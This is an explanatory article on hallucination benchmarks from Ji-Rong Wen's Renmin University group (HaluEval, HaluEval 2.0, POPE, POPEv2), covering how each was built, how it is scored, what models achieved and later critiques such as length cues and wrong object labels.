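# Hallucination research by Ji-Rong Wen's group: HaluEval, POPE and the work that followed

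## What hallucination is and what the group set out to measure

In AI research, a hallucination is model output that conflicts with its source or with known facts, or that nobody can verify. Researchers usually use the term for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word, and they can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Similarly, vision-language models, which join a language model to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures, sometimes describe things that are not in the picture.

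In May 2023 the group of Ji-Rong Wen, a computer scientist at Renmin University of China in Beijing, released two tests of hallucination. HaluEval tests whether a language model can recognise false text. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests whether a vision-language model reports objects that are not in a picture.

### The people

Wen is executive dean of the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin. He joined the university in 2013 after 14 years at Microsoft Research Asia, where he managed a web search group. Junyi Li and Xiaoxue Cheng led HaluEval as equal contributors, as did Yifan Li, Yifan Du and Kun Zhou for POPE. Junyi Li and Yifan Li each went on to lead a follow-up study. Wayne Xin Zhao, who works on data mining and language processing at the same school, is the corresponding author of both papers. Wen is listed last on both, as senior researchers usually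 are. The findings are therefore the teams' results rather than Wen's personal views.

### What counts as a hallucination

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its definition of hallucination with a request to ChatGPT, "Retrieve the oldest photo of a cat". ChatGPT replied that the question had no definitive answer, then offered a candidate, an 1840 daguerreotype by Antoine Claudet called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", and described the cat as on a table looking into the camera. Human labellers could not verify any of this and marked the title, the photographer and the date as hallucinated. The definition has to cover unverifiable claims as well as false ones because it is hard to prove that no such photograph exists.

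A text can conflict with its source without conflicting with the facts, and vice versa. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news text that wrongly calls a Taylor Swift album "1988" instead of "1989". A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the source but factually wrong, while one that silently corrects it is accurate but unfaithful. HaluEval's definition of hallucination includes both kinds of conflict.

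Researchers disagree about the unverifiable cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, but they concede that many people would exempt some of it, such as a plausible idea for a research paper. Wen's group has treated these cases in two different ways. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, list unverifiable claims as one type of hallucination, but their scoring for HaluEval 2.0, the successor to HaluEval, counts only the statements that an automatic judge labels false. Hallucination rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

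Object hallucination is the special case in which the source is a picture and the model says it contains an object that is not there. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, show a photograph of a meal in which models reported a "meat bowl", a "bottle", a "beverage" and a "condiment" that were not there. The team relied mostly on MSCOCO, a public image collection labelled for 80 kinds of object, to decide what is in a picture. They left errors of number, attribute and position for later work, so POPE does not measure mistakes such as calling a red car blue.

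### How a vision-language model works

A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a language model, and a smaller network that connects them. Li and colleagues describe its training in three steps.

1. Developers train the vision encoder on images and the language model on text, separately. In practice they usually take existing ones.
2. They train the joined system on images with captions, until the language model can write a sensible caption for a picture.
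3. They apply instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Here each instruction concerns a particular image.

In the second and third steps developers may adjust only some of the parts and leave the others fixed.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe how such a model processes a picture and a question. The vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, e₁ to eₙ, each a list of *d* numbers. A projection layer multiplies them by a matrix W to produce vectors of length *m*, the length the language model uses for words. The model then processes the picture's vectors and the question's vectors together, layer by layer. After the final layer, an output head converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The model outputs one word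 or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

When a model answers "Yes" to a question about a chair, it is producing a likely next word, and no separate step checks that word against the picture. The image influences the probabilities, but so do the wording of the question, the text the model has already written, and what it learned in training about which words tend to occur together.

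### Why the group did the work

When HaluEval appeared, language models already ran inside products with millions of users, such as the coding assistant Copilot. Most earlier research had studied why small models built for one task hallucinate. Li and colleagues wanted to know what kinds of content the new general-purpose models hallucinate, and how often.

Earlier studies had found hallucination both in language models and in the older, smaller vision-language systems, so in POPE, Li and colleagues asked whether a combination of the two would also hallucinate. To show why this matters, they give the example of a self-driving car, which could misread its surroundings and make a wrong decision in an unexpected situation, with serious consequences for safety. However, they tested general-purpose models on everyday photographs, not driving systems. A driving system can also make the opposite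 error to hallucination, by missing a pedestrian who is there.

HaluEval 2.0 followed in January 2024. By then many groups were studying how to detect hallucinations, why they arise or how to reduce them, but mostly one question at a time. Li and colleagues set out to study all three in a single set of experiments. They name clinical diagnosis as a use that unreliable text holds back. POPEv2 came in August 2025, when models still hallucinated even though developers had greatly enlarged their training sets. Qwen2-VL, one of the models in that study, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or word fragments, with images counted in the same units). Li and colleagues therefore asked how well such models use the data they already have, and tested them on images from the models' own training data.

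### Recognising a hallucination and avoiding one

Judging whether a text contains a hallucination is a different ability from writing a text without one. Zhang and colleagues call the tests of these abilities "discrimination" and "generation", and illustrate them with the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. In a generation test, the model answers freely and the tester checks the answer. In a discrimination test, the model chooses from a list of answers that includes wrong ones such as "You grow watermelons in your stomach".

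| Test | Date | What the model has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | May 2023 | Judge whether a given answer, reply or summary contains a hallucination | Recognition |
| POPE | May 2023 | Answer "Yes" or "No" to "Is there a … in the image?" | Accuracy about objects that the tester names |
| HaluEval 2.0 | January 2024 | Write answers to factual questions | Hallucination in the model's own text |
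| POPEv2 | August 2025 | Answer POPE's question about training images, half of them with the object blacked out | As POPE |

One part of HaluEval, in which people labelled ChatGPT's own answers, does measure the production of hallucinations, but only for that model. POPE falls between measuring production and measuring recognition. A false "Yes" is the model's own statement, which counts as an object hallucination, but the tester chose the object, so POPE does not directly measure what a model would add to a description unprompted.

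Recognition is convenient to test because researchers can plant the errors themselves and so know exactly where they are. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, point out that natural hallucinations are fairly rare, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. Recognizing hallucinations is also useful in itself, since people cannot check all the text that models now produce. Models are still far from perfect at it. Of the fourteen that Qiu and colleagues tested, the best judged about 84% of factual passages correctly, and most of the others between 50% and 70%. The fourteen did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

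*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect some link between judging statements correctly and generating correct ones. Its proof uses a language model's probabilities to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. If this classification is often wrong, the model must also generate errors at a substantial rate, provided that false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and if the right date never appeared in the training data, the model has no basis for telling them apart. The proof does not show that good judgement prevents errors. It also measures judgement by the model's internal probabilities, which may differ from the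 "Yes" or "No" the model gives when asked for a verdict in HaluEval.

In HaluEval 2.0, Li and colleagues compared eleven models' hallucination rates with their recognition scores from the first test. They concluded that the two are related and that avoiding hallucination is harder than recognising it. Alpaca, a small open model, supports the first conclusion because it did badly on both measures. But a model that recognises hallucinations better does not always hallucinate less. On questions from HotpotQA, a collection used in both tests, Alpaca recognised 6.68% of cases correctly and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 recognised 49.65%. Yet 70.53% of text-davinci-003's written answers contained a false statement, against 65.65% of Alpaca's. Text-davinci-003 did better when individual statements were counted, with 25.25% false against Alpaca's 29.57%. Li and colleagues reported no correlation coefficient,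 and the figures support little more than the claim that the two measures are related.

Pictures allow a more direct experiment, because the same model can both describe an image and answer questions about it. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, to describe a room. Its description included a wall clock that was not there, but the model answered "No" when asked whether there was a clock in the image. They repeated this with captions for 500 MSCOCO images, asking about every object the model had made up and deleting it from the caption if the model answered "No". The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of hallucinated objects among all objects mentioned fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

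As Chen and colleagues say, this is a gap between the two abilities. They argue that a specific question weakens the influence of habitual word patterns, which dominate when the model writes freely. The fall from 14.3% to 9.3% means that the model rejected some of its invented objects when asked about them but still confirmed most of them. A good POPE score is some evidence that a model's descriptions are reliable, but a model can correctly say in POPE that an object is absent and still include it in a caption.

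### How the tests score answers

Most of these tests use "Yes" or "No" questions, and the usual measures for them can make a model that has learned nothing look good. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions, and the right answer is "Yes" for 50 and "No" for the other 50.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true "Yes" cases that the model finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

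F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the right answer is "Yes" for 50 of 100 questions. A model that always says "Yes" gets 50 answers right, so its accuracy is 50%. Its precision is also 50%, because half of its "Yes" answers are right. It finds all 50 true "Yes" cases, so its recall is 100%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. This is the constant-answer baseline, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question. The last column below is the true negative rate, the share of questions whose right answer is "No" that the model answers correctly.

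| Behaviour on the 100 questions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Always "No" | 50% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Coin toss, on average | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 50% | 50% |
| Right on 35 of each 50 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

F1 treats the two constant answers very differently, because it gives no credit for a correct "No". It also puts the model that always says "Yes" only 3.3 points below one that answers 70% of the questions correctly. This matters for POPE, whose main measure is F1: an F1 in the high sixties can come from a model that ignores the picture altogether. Li and colleagues also report how often each model says "Yes", which exposes the trick. (Their verbal description of precision and recall is loose, but their numbers fit the standard definitions given here.)

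HaluEval scores models by accuracy, and the baseline depends on how many of the texts contain a hallucination. If half of them do, the baseline is 50%. If only 20 of the 100 texts did, a model that always answered "No" would score 80% while detecting none of them.

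## HaluEval: can a language model recognise false text?

HaluEval has two parts. The larger has 30,000 items, each pairing a correct text with a false version that ChatGPT was asked to write. The smaller has 5,000 answers that ChatGPT gave to general instructions, which people checked and labelled for hallucinations. In both parts, the model under test judges whether a text contains a hallucination, answering "Yes" or "No".

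### How ChatGPT wrote the false texts

Li and colleagues took 10,000 items from each of three public datasets. HotpotQA contains questions about facts in Wikipedia, OpenDialKG contains conversations that draw on a store of facts, and CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with human-written summaries. Each item already had a correct answer, reply or summary, and ChatGPT produced a false counterpart to it in two steps.

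In the first step, ChatGPT received instructions with worked examples. The question in one example is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. According to the accompanying passage, drivers can reach the road by U.S. Highway 60, the historic Midland Trail, so the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60". The sample hallucinated answer is "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT then received a new passage, question and right answer, and had to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. It did this twice for each item, once after receiving all the instructions in a single message and once after receiving them piece by piece in a conversation. The team expected the two methods to produce different kinds of error.

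In the second step, ChatGPT chose between its two false answers. The team first showed it examples that paired a right answer with a false one, such as Highway 60 with Highway 70, and marked the right answer as the correct choice. They then asked it for the "best and correct" of its two false answers. ChatGPT could only choose the one that looked more like a right answer, and the team added that one to HaluEval. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated answer is "Labour Party".

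This method is cheap, but it relies on ChatGPT to follow a complicated instruction tens of thousands of times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's ability to do so limits the quality of the samples, and that the process still needs quality control. They describe no human check of the false texts. One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate a hallucinated summary from a right one. The source is a news story about a neglected chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park. The hallucinated summary places the park in Cardiff, which the story as quoted never mentions. But the right summary also mentions Cardiff Bay, so a model that checked both against the story would have grounds to reject both.

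### The answers that people labelled

For the smaller part, the team started from the 52,000 instructions used to train the small open model Alpaca. ChatGPT answered each instruction three times, and the team measured how similar the three answers were in meaning. They kept the 5,000 instructions with the least similar answers, because earlier research suggested that a model's answers diverge when it is making things up.

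Three people then checked each response for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content, and the majority decided the label. (Elsewhere, these tests don't count irrelevant content as hallucination.) Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.811, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is high, although the team had hired the thirty candidates whose trial labels best matched the researchers' own. The labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses, or 19.5%.

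That figure probably overstates ChatGPT's everyday rate, because the team picked the 5,000 instructions from a pool of 52,000 as ones on which ChatGPT seemed likely to hallucinate. If none of the other answers contained a hallucination, the rate for the whole pool would be 977 in 52,000, or 1.9%, so the real rate is at least that and probably below 19.5%. It is hard to be more definite because the filter is crude. Three short stories written to the same instruction will differ a great deal without any of them being false, and stories are among the most common topics in this part of HaluEval.

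### How well models recognised the errors in 2023

For the larger part of HaluEval, the team randomly picked either the correct or the false version of each item and asked models to judge it. Models were given the source article with each summary, but for questions and dialogue they were not given the facts behind the right answer, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. The table gives the accuracy of six of the eleven models. The last two rows give the accuracy of always answering "yes" or always answering "no", calculated from the share of texts that contain a hallucination.

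| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | User queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 69.78% | 64.73% | 57.75% | 75.00% |
| ChatGPT | 62.59% | 72.40% | 58.53% | 79.44% |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.05% | 60.81% | 47.77% | 80.42% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 49.60% | 43.99% | 49.55% | 20.46% |
| GPT-3 | 49.21% | 50.02% | 51.23% | 72.72% |
| Alpaca (7B) | 6.68% | 17.55% | 20.63% | 9.54% |
| Always "No" | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 80.46% |
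| Always "Yes" | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 19.54% |

ChatGPT had the best scores on dialogue and summaries, even though the filtering step had selected errors that ChatGPT itself found plausible. But its score on summaries was not far above chance, and GPT-3 was at chance on all three tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the false texts were hard to spot because they differ from the true ones in only a few key facts.

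On the user queries, always answering "No" scores 80.46%, and none of the models, including the five left out of the table, beats that. Llama 2's 20.46% is close to the score for always answering "Yes". These scores therefore give little evidence that any of the models could pick out the hallucinated responses. A second table in the paper gives ChatGPT 86.22% on the same queries, which would beat always answering "No", but the paper does not explain why the two ChatGPT figures differ.

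Alpaca's scores are also strangely low. A model that guesses "Yes" or "No" at random should get about half the questions right, so a score of 6.68% probably means that Alpaca often gave no usable answer. If so, it is a poor example of the link between recognising hallucinations and avoiding them, though the group later used it as one in HaluEval 2.0.

### Which errors ChatGPT missed

Accuracy does not distinguish between missing a hallucination and rejecting a correct text. Li and colleagues report only the number of hallucinations that ChatGPT missed, but subtracting it from the total number of errors gives the number of false alarms, or correct texts that ChatGPT rejected. On 10,000 questions, an accuracy of 62.59% means about 3,741 errors. ChatGPT missed 3,109 hallucinations, which leaves 632 false alarms. The table below shows the same calculation for the other tasks, based on the paper's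 figures and assuming that half of the texts were hallucinated.

| Task | Errors | Missed hallucinations | False alarms | Share of false texts missed | Share of correct texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,741 | 3,109 | 632 | 62% | 13% |
| Dialogue | 2,760 | 891 | 1,869 | 18% | 37% |
| Summaries | 4,147 | 3,868 | 279 | 77% | 6% |

On these figures, someone using ChatGPT to screen text would let through too many false answers and summaries. With dialogue, they would instead discard too many correct replies, since ChatGPT rejected more than a third of them.

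The paper also sorts the missed hallucinations by type. In each task, more than half belong to the first type, and Li and colleagues infer that models lack the relevant knowledge or fail to connect it. However, they do not compare these counts with how common each type is overall, although an appendix gives those figures.

| Task | Type of error | In the dataset | Missed by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
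| Questions | Misunderstands the question | 2,280 | 1,559 |
| Questions | Contradicts the facts | 1,378 | 245 |
| Questions | Too general or too specific | 5,102 | 278 |
| Questions | Does not follow from the passage | 1,240 | 1,027 |
| Dialogue | Swaps in a similar name or thing | 8,330 | 465 |
| Dialogue | Swaps in a dissimilar one | 1,196 | 344 |
| Dialogue | Swaps in one of a different kind | 474 | 82 |
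| Summaries | True, but not in the article | 2,614 | 3,106 |
| Summaries | False | 3,562 | 705 |
| Summaries | Contradicts the article | 3,824 | 57 |

In dialogue, the first type appears to be the easiest for ChatGPT to recognise. It makes up 83% of the false replies but only 52% of the misses. If half of each type entered the test, ChatGPT missed about 11% of the first type, 58% of the second and 35% of the third.

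The summary figures cannot all be right, since ChatGPT cannot have missed 3,106 errors of a type that occurs only 2,614 times. The question figures are also inconsistent, because only about 1,140 of the 2,280 misunderstandings should have been in the test, yet the paper reports 1,559 misses. Perhaps the team counted misses in a separate run over all 10,000 false answers. ChatGPT would then have missed only 31% of them, and its errors on questions would include more false alarms than misses. This would still not explain the summary figures. ChatGPT's tendency to judge correct dialogue false appears whether or not there was a separate run, so it is the safest of these findings.

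Just over half of HaluEval's false answers to questions come from the instruction to be too general or too specific. An answer such as "a highway in Kentucky" would follow that instruction without being false, and it is doubtful that such an answer is a hallucination.

### What helped ChatGPT recognise them

Li and colleagues tried to improve ChatGPT's judgement by giving it relevant facts from Wikipedia, asking it to write out its reasoning, or showing it the correct version as well.

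| Method | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | User queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 62.59% | 72.40% | 58.53% | 86.22% |
| With retrieved facts | 76.83% | 73.80% | not tested | 90.73% |
| With reasoning steps | 59.58% | 71.39% | 61.21% | 86.50% |
| With the correct version | 49.19% | 68.67% | 49.46% | not tested |

Retrieved facts helped most, raising accuracy on questions by 14 points. This is a favourable case because HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, so the retrieved text is likely to contain the correct answer, and the model only has to compare it with the answer it is judging. The gain on dialogue was small. Reasoning helped a little with summaries, where the model already had the evidence, and slightly hurt on questions and dialogue. Models of 2023 had little training in extended reasoning, so this result is a poor guide to later models.

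The last row is the most surprising, because ChatGPT fell to chance on questions and summaries when it saw the correct version, which should have made the task easier. The team took this as a sign that the true and false versions are very similar and that HaluEval is therefore a demanding test. Later work gives reason to doubt that the versions are so similar.

### Cues that give the false answers away

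The instructions allowed a hallucinated answer to be about five words longer than the right one. Since many right answers are only a word or two long, length can help identify the false answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a study of detecting errors from a model's internal activity, reports that HaluEval's correct answers are on average 11.6 tokens shorter than its false ones. Always picking the shorter answer is right 95.9% of the time. Vocabulary is also a cue, because people wrote the correct answers and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. A simple classifier that looked only at which words an answer contained reached an AUC of 0.966. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers excluded HaluEval from their experiments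 for these reasons.

So the pairs that ChatGPT could not tell apart in 2023 differ clearly in length. ChatGPT had not been told that length mattered, and in the main test it was given only one answer at a time. The cues are a more serious problem for detectors trained on HaluEval's own examples. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to detect hallucinations in several datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's questions, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, which contain errors that models made without being asked to.

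Chen and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge without any such training, and its F1 was 0.825 on HaluEval, 0.617 on RAGTruth and 0.694 on TRIVIA+. Part of this drop may occur because F1 tends to fall when hallucinations are rarer, and they make up half of the HaluEval questions but only 29% of RAGTruth and 35% of TRIVIA+. A detector that makes almost no errors scores close to 1 however rare hallucinations are, so their rarity cannot explain the trained model's drop. That model had evidently learned something specific to HaluEval.

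The same researchers warn that labels can be wrong when a model is asked to write errors. A text labelled false may contain no error, and a text labelled correct may contain an unplanned one.

HaluEval probably exaggerates a difference in length that also exists in ordinary output. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that when models wrote answers freely, the wrong ones tended to be longer, and that length alone often detected hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods did.

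The summaries offer fewer shortcuts. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, ran small detectors on a laptop for all three tasks. On questions, measuring how much of the answer's wording overlaps with the source passage gave an AUC of 0.817, with *more* overlap indicating a hallucination. This may be another effect of length, since a longer answer has more words to share. On summaries the same measure gave 0.563, close to guessing. Their best combined detector scored 0.873 on questions, 0.749 on dialogue and 0.574 on summaries. Much of the weakness on summaries arose because they cut articles off after 800 characters, when the median article has 3,458. Checking each sentence against every part of the article raised the score to 0.683. They note that most earlier studies reported only the question results. Much of the published evidence therefore comes from the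 part of HaluEval with the strongest known cues.

### Later scores and uses

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) included HaluEval in a suite of more than 40 safety and security tests. Across HaluEval's three tasks combined, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 76.37%, DeepSeek Chat 75.04%, Grok 3 71.33% and GPT-4o 70.07%. ChatGPT's three scores from 2023 average 64.5%. GPT-4o's score is less than six points higher, a small gain for a far more capable model. Differences in prompts may explain some of this, and doubtful labels would limit any model's score. All four systems are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

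Scores also depend on whether the model receives the source passage, because the question task then measures careful reading rather than largely measuring knowledge of obscure facts. In aiXamine's example prompt, the model must judge from world knowledge, as in the original test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 81.5% of HaluEval's questions correctly with the passage. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge of factual consistency, wrongly flagged only 7% of HaluEval's correct answers, whereas a method that compared texts by numerical similarity flagged all of them. Missed hallucinations matter as much as these false alarms.

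This helps to explain why researchers classify HaluEval differently. Qi and colleagues list it among tests of general factuality, while Faujdar and Kadvani treat it as a test of faithfulness to a source. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) cite it as an example of how the field uses the same tests for both. They also warn that fixed public test sets can end up in models' training data, which would inflate scores. The modest HaluEval scores in aiXamine show no obvious sign of this.

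Some newer work keeps HaluEval's questions but no longer tests detectors on its false answers. In *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, models write their own answers from HaluEval's passages without seeing the false answers, which are used only to help score the new ones. The detector then has to find errors that models made naturally, without the cues from ChatGPT's writing. The drawback is that somebody has to decide whether each new answer is right, and automatic judges differ widely in how well they do this. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made between 33 and 49 errors per run, while Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, made 93 in one of its runs.

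## POPE: does the model see objects that are not there?

Before POPE, researchers usually measured object hallucination with CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a method from 2018. A model writes a caption for a picture, and a program compares the objects in the caption with the picture's labels. Two formulas turn the comparison into scores:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

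CHAIR_S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose a caption mentions a dog, a couch, a book and a clock, but the picture contains no clock. The per-object rate (CHAIR_I) for this caption is 25%. In the per-caption rate (CHAIR_S), the caption counts as one with a hallucination.

### Why the group wanted a different test

Li and colleagues used CHAIR to test five vision-language models from 2023 on MSCOCO images. They asked for captions with two prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The prompts mean nearly the same thing, but the second roughly doubled the per-object hallucination rate for some models.

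| Model | Per-object rate, "short caption" | Per-object rate, "brief description" | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8% | 30.2% | 35.8, then 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 18.8% | 64.3, then 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1% | 18.2% | 11.6, then 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7% | 9.2% | 24.7, then 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6% | 2.5% | 8.5, then 7.5 |

The share of LLaVA's captions with at least one hallucinated object rose from 32.7% on the first request to 62.7% on the second. LLaVA also went from doing slightly better than MultiModal-GPT to doing slightly worse.

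Some of this is a real change in behaviour, because a longer description covers more of the scene and gives the model more chances to name something absent. But it means that a difference between two models' CHAIR scores partly reflects how much each one writes. InstructBLIP had the best scores and also wrote the shortest captions. Li and colleagues also objected that CHAIR needs hand-written rules to match the words in a caption to object names, and these rules can misclassify objects.

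### Which objects the models invented

The group then checked how often the absent objects that models mentioned were common ones. For each image, they calculated the share of hallucinated objects that belonged to the ten most frequent of MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object, then averaged this share over all images. The averages for the four models were between 42% and 55%. If the models had hallucinated every kind equally often, the average would have been about 12.5%.

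The researchers also checked whether the hallucinated objects were ones that often appear with an object in the picture. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with a dining table in MSCOCO.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the instruction-tuning data. Developers had built most of it from MSCOCO, so the models learned which objects are common there and which appear together. The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the team did not train a model on data with a different balance of objects, and objects common in MSCOCO are often common elsewhere too. The effects of frequency and co-occurrence are also hard to separate, since a very frequent object will appear with many others.

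### How POPE works

POPE removes the caption. The tester names an object, and the model only has to say whether it is in the picture. The team picked 500 MSCOCO images at random from those with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each in the form "Is there a … in the image?". Three questions name objects from the image's labels, so the right answer is "Yes". The other three name absent objects, which the team chose in three ways:

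- In the *random* setting, they drew absent objects at random.
- In the *popular* setting, they took the three objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but absent from this image.
- In the *adversarial* setting, they ranked all objects by how often they appear alongside the ones in the image, and took the top three that are absent.

As an invented example, take a photograph of an empty kitchen with an oven, a sink, a refrigerator and a clock. The "Yes" questions might ask about the oven, the sink and the refrigerator in every setting. Only the "No" questions change:

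| Setting | Absent objects in the questions |
|---|---|
| Random | Zebra, snowboard, train |
| Popular | Person, chair, car |
| Adversarial | Microwave, bowl, cup |

A model that guesses from what kitchens usually contain will correctly say that there is no zebra in the image, but may well wrongly say that there is a microwave. Each setting has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "Yes" and half "No".

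### The results in 2023

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | Share of "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.73% | 81.37% | 74.37% | 68.97% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.83% | 68.30% | 66.60% | 66.67% |
| LLaVA | 54.43% | 52.43% | 50.77% | 99.10% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.30% | 50.63% | 50.67% | 98.67% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.03% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 100.00% |

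InstructBLIP's decline came almost entirely from the "No" questions. In every setting, it found about 93% to 94% of the objects that were present. Because half the questions have the answer "Yes", accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, so the true negative rate can be calculated from the other two. It fell from about 84% in the random setting to 69% in the popular setting and 55% in the adversarial setting. The adversarial setting asks about absent objects that usually accompany those in the picture, and InstructBLIP said that almost half of them were present. This supports the group's earlier finding with a different method, since here the model did not choose which objects to mention.

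The bottom three models said "Yes" to nearly everything, but at least one of them, LLaVA, evidently had some visual ability that this habit concealed. LLaVA scored 50.51 on A-OKVQA and 47.60 on GQA, two collections of ordinary questions about images. MiniGPT-4 scored only 38.69 and 42.24, despite its higher POPE scores. Li and colleagues conclude that hallucination and the ability to answer questions about images are separate qualities, and that developers should test both.

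### Is POPE more stable than CHAIR?

The group's main argument for POPE was that rewording the question hardly changes the result. They gave LLaVA four versions of the POPE question and four requests for a caption.

| POPE question | F1 |
|---|---|
| "Is there a … in the image?" | 68.65 |
| "Does the image contain a …?" | 66.83 |
| "Have you noticed a … in the image?" | 66.67 |
| "Can you see a … in the image?" | 67.58 |

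With the four caption requests, CHAIR's per-object rate ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. The standard deviation was 0.78 for POPE and 3.22 for CHAIR. But LLaVA was a poor choice for this test because it answered "Yes" to more than 95% of the questions, so its F1 was bound to stay close to the 66.7 it would get by always answering "Yes". Its best result was only two points above that baseline, and with the "Have you noticed" wording it had no advantage at all. The test would have been informative with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4, which gave a real mixture of answers.

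The group did use those two models to check whether POPE answers agree with captions. InstructBLIP said "No" to 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 said "No" to 1,445, and five appeared. In the other direction, InstructBLIP answered "Yes" about all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 about 961 of 1,034. (If MiniGPT-4 denied only five of the objects in its captions, another 68 received neither a "Yes" nor a "No". Li and colleagues note that models sometimes answer without using either word.)

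This is better evidence that the answers mean something, but it is weaker than it looks. If the captions covered the same 500 images, InstructBLIP mentioned only about 1.3 objects per image, so it was unlikely to mention any particular object. Most of the objects it denied were also absent from the images. LLaVA-1.5 writes longer captions, and Chen, Yang and colleagues later found many objects that it mentioned in a caption and then denied when asked.

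### Wrong labels

POPE's scores are only as reliable as the object labels they are based on. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this when they replaced MSCOCO's human labels with those of SEEM, a program that outlines and names the objects in a picture. The ranking of the three models they tested stayed mostly the same, but in the adversarial setting MiniGPT-4's F1 fell from 71.37 to 62.70 and InstructBLIP's from 78.45 to 71.96. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer division of the picture into objects.

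The human labels contain many errors too. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 images by consensus.

| Original answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all settings | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

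Most of the wrong "Yes" labels involve something similar or related to the object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "No" labels are mostly for objects that are easy to overlook, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Other cases are ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and compared 17 open models on the original and revised versions of the benchmark. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth by mean F1, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The original labels had favoured models that answer "Yes" more readily than the 78B model does. On those labels it seemed to miss 254 of 1,500 objects, but on the corrected ones it missed only about 78 of 1,180. Most of the objects it had seemed to miss were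 therefore either absent from the images or open to reasonable dispute.

The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score because the top ten models were within 1.3 points of one another on the original test. Still, a difference of one or two points on the original POPE is weak evidence that one model hallucinates less than another.

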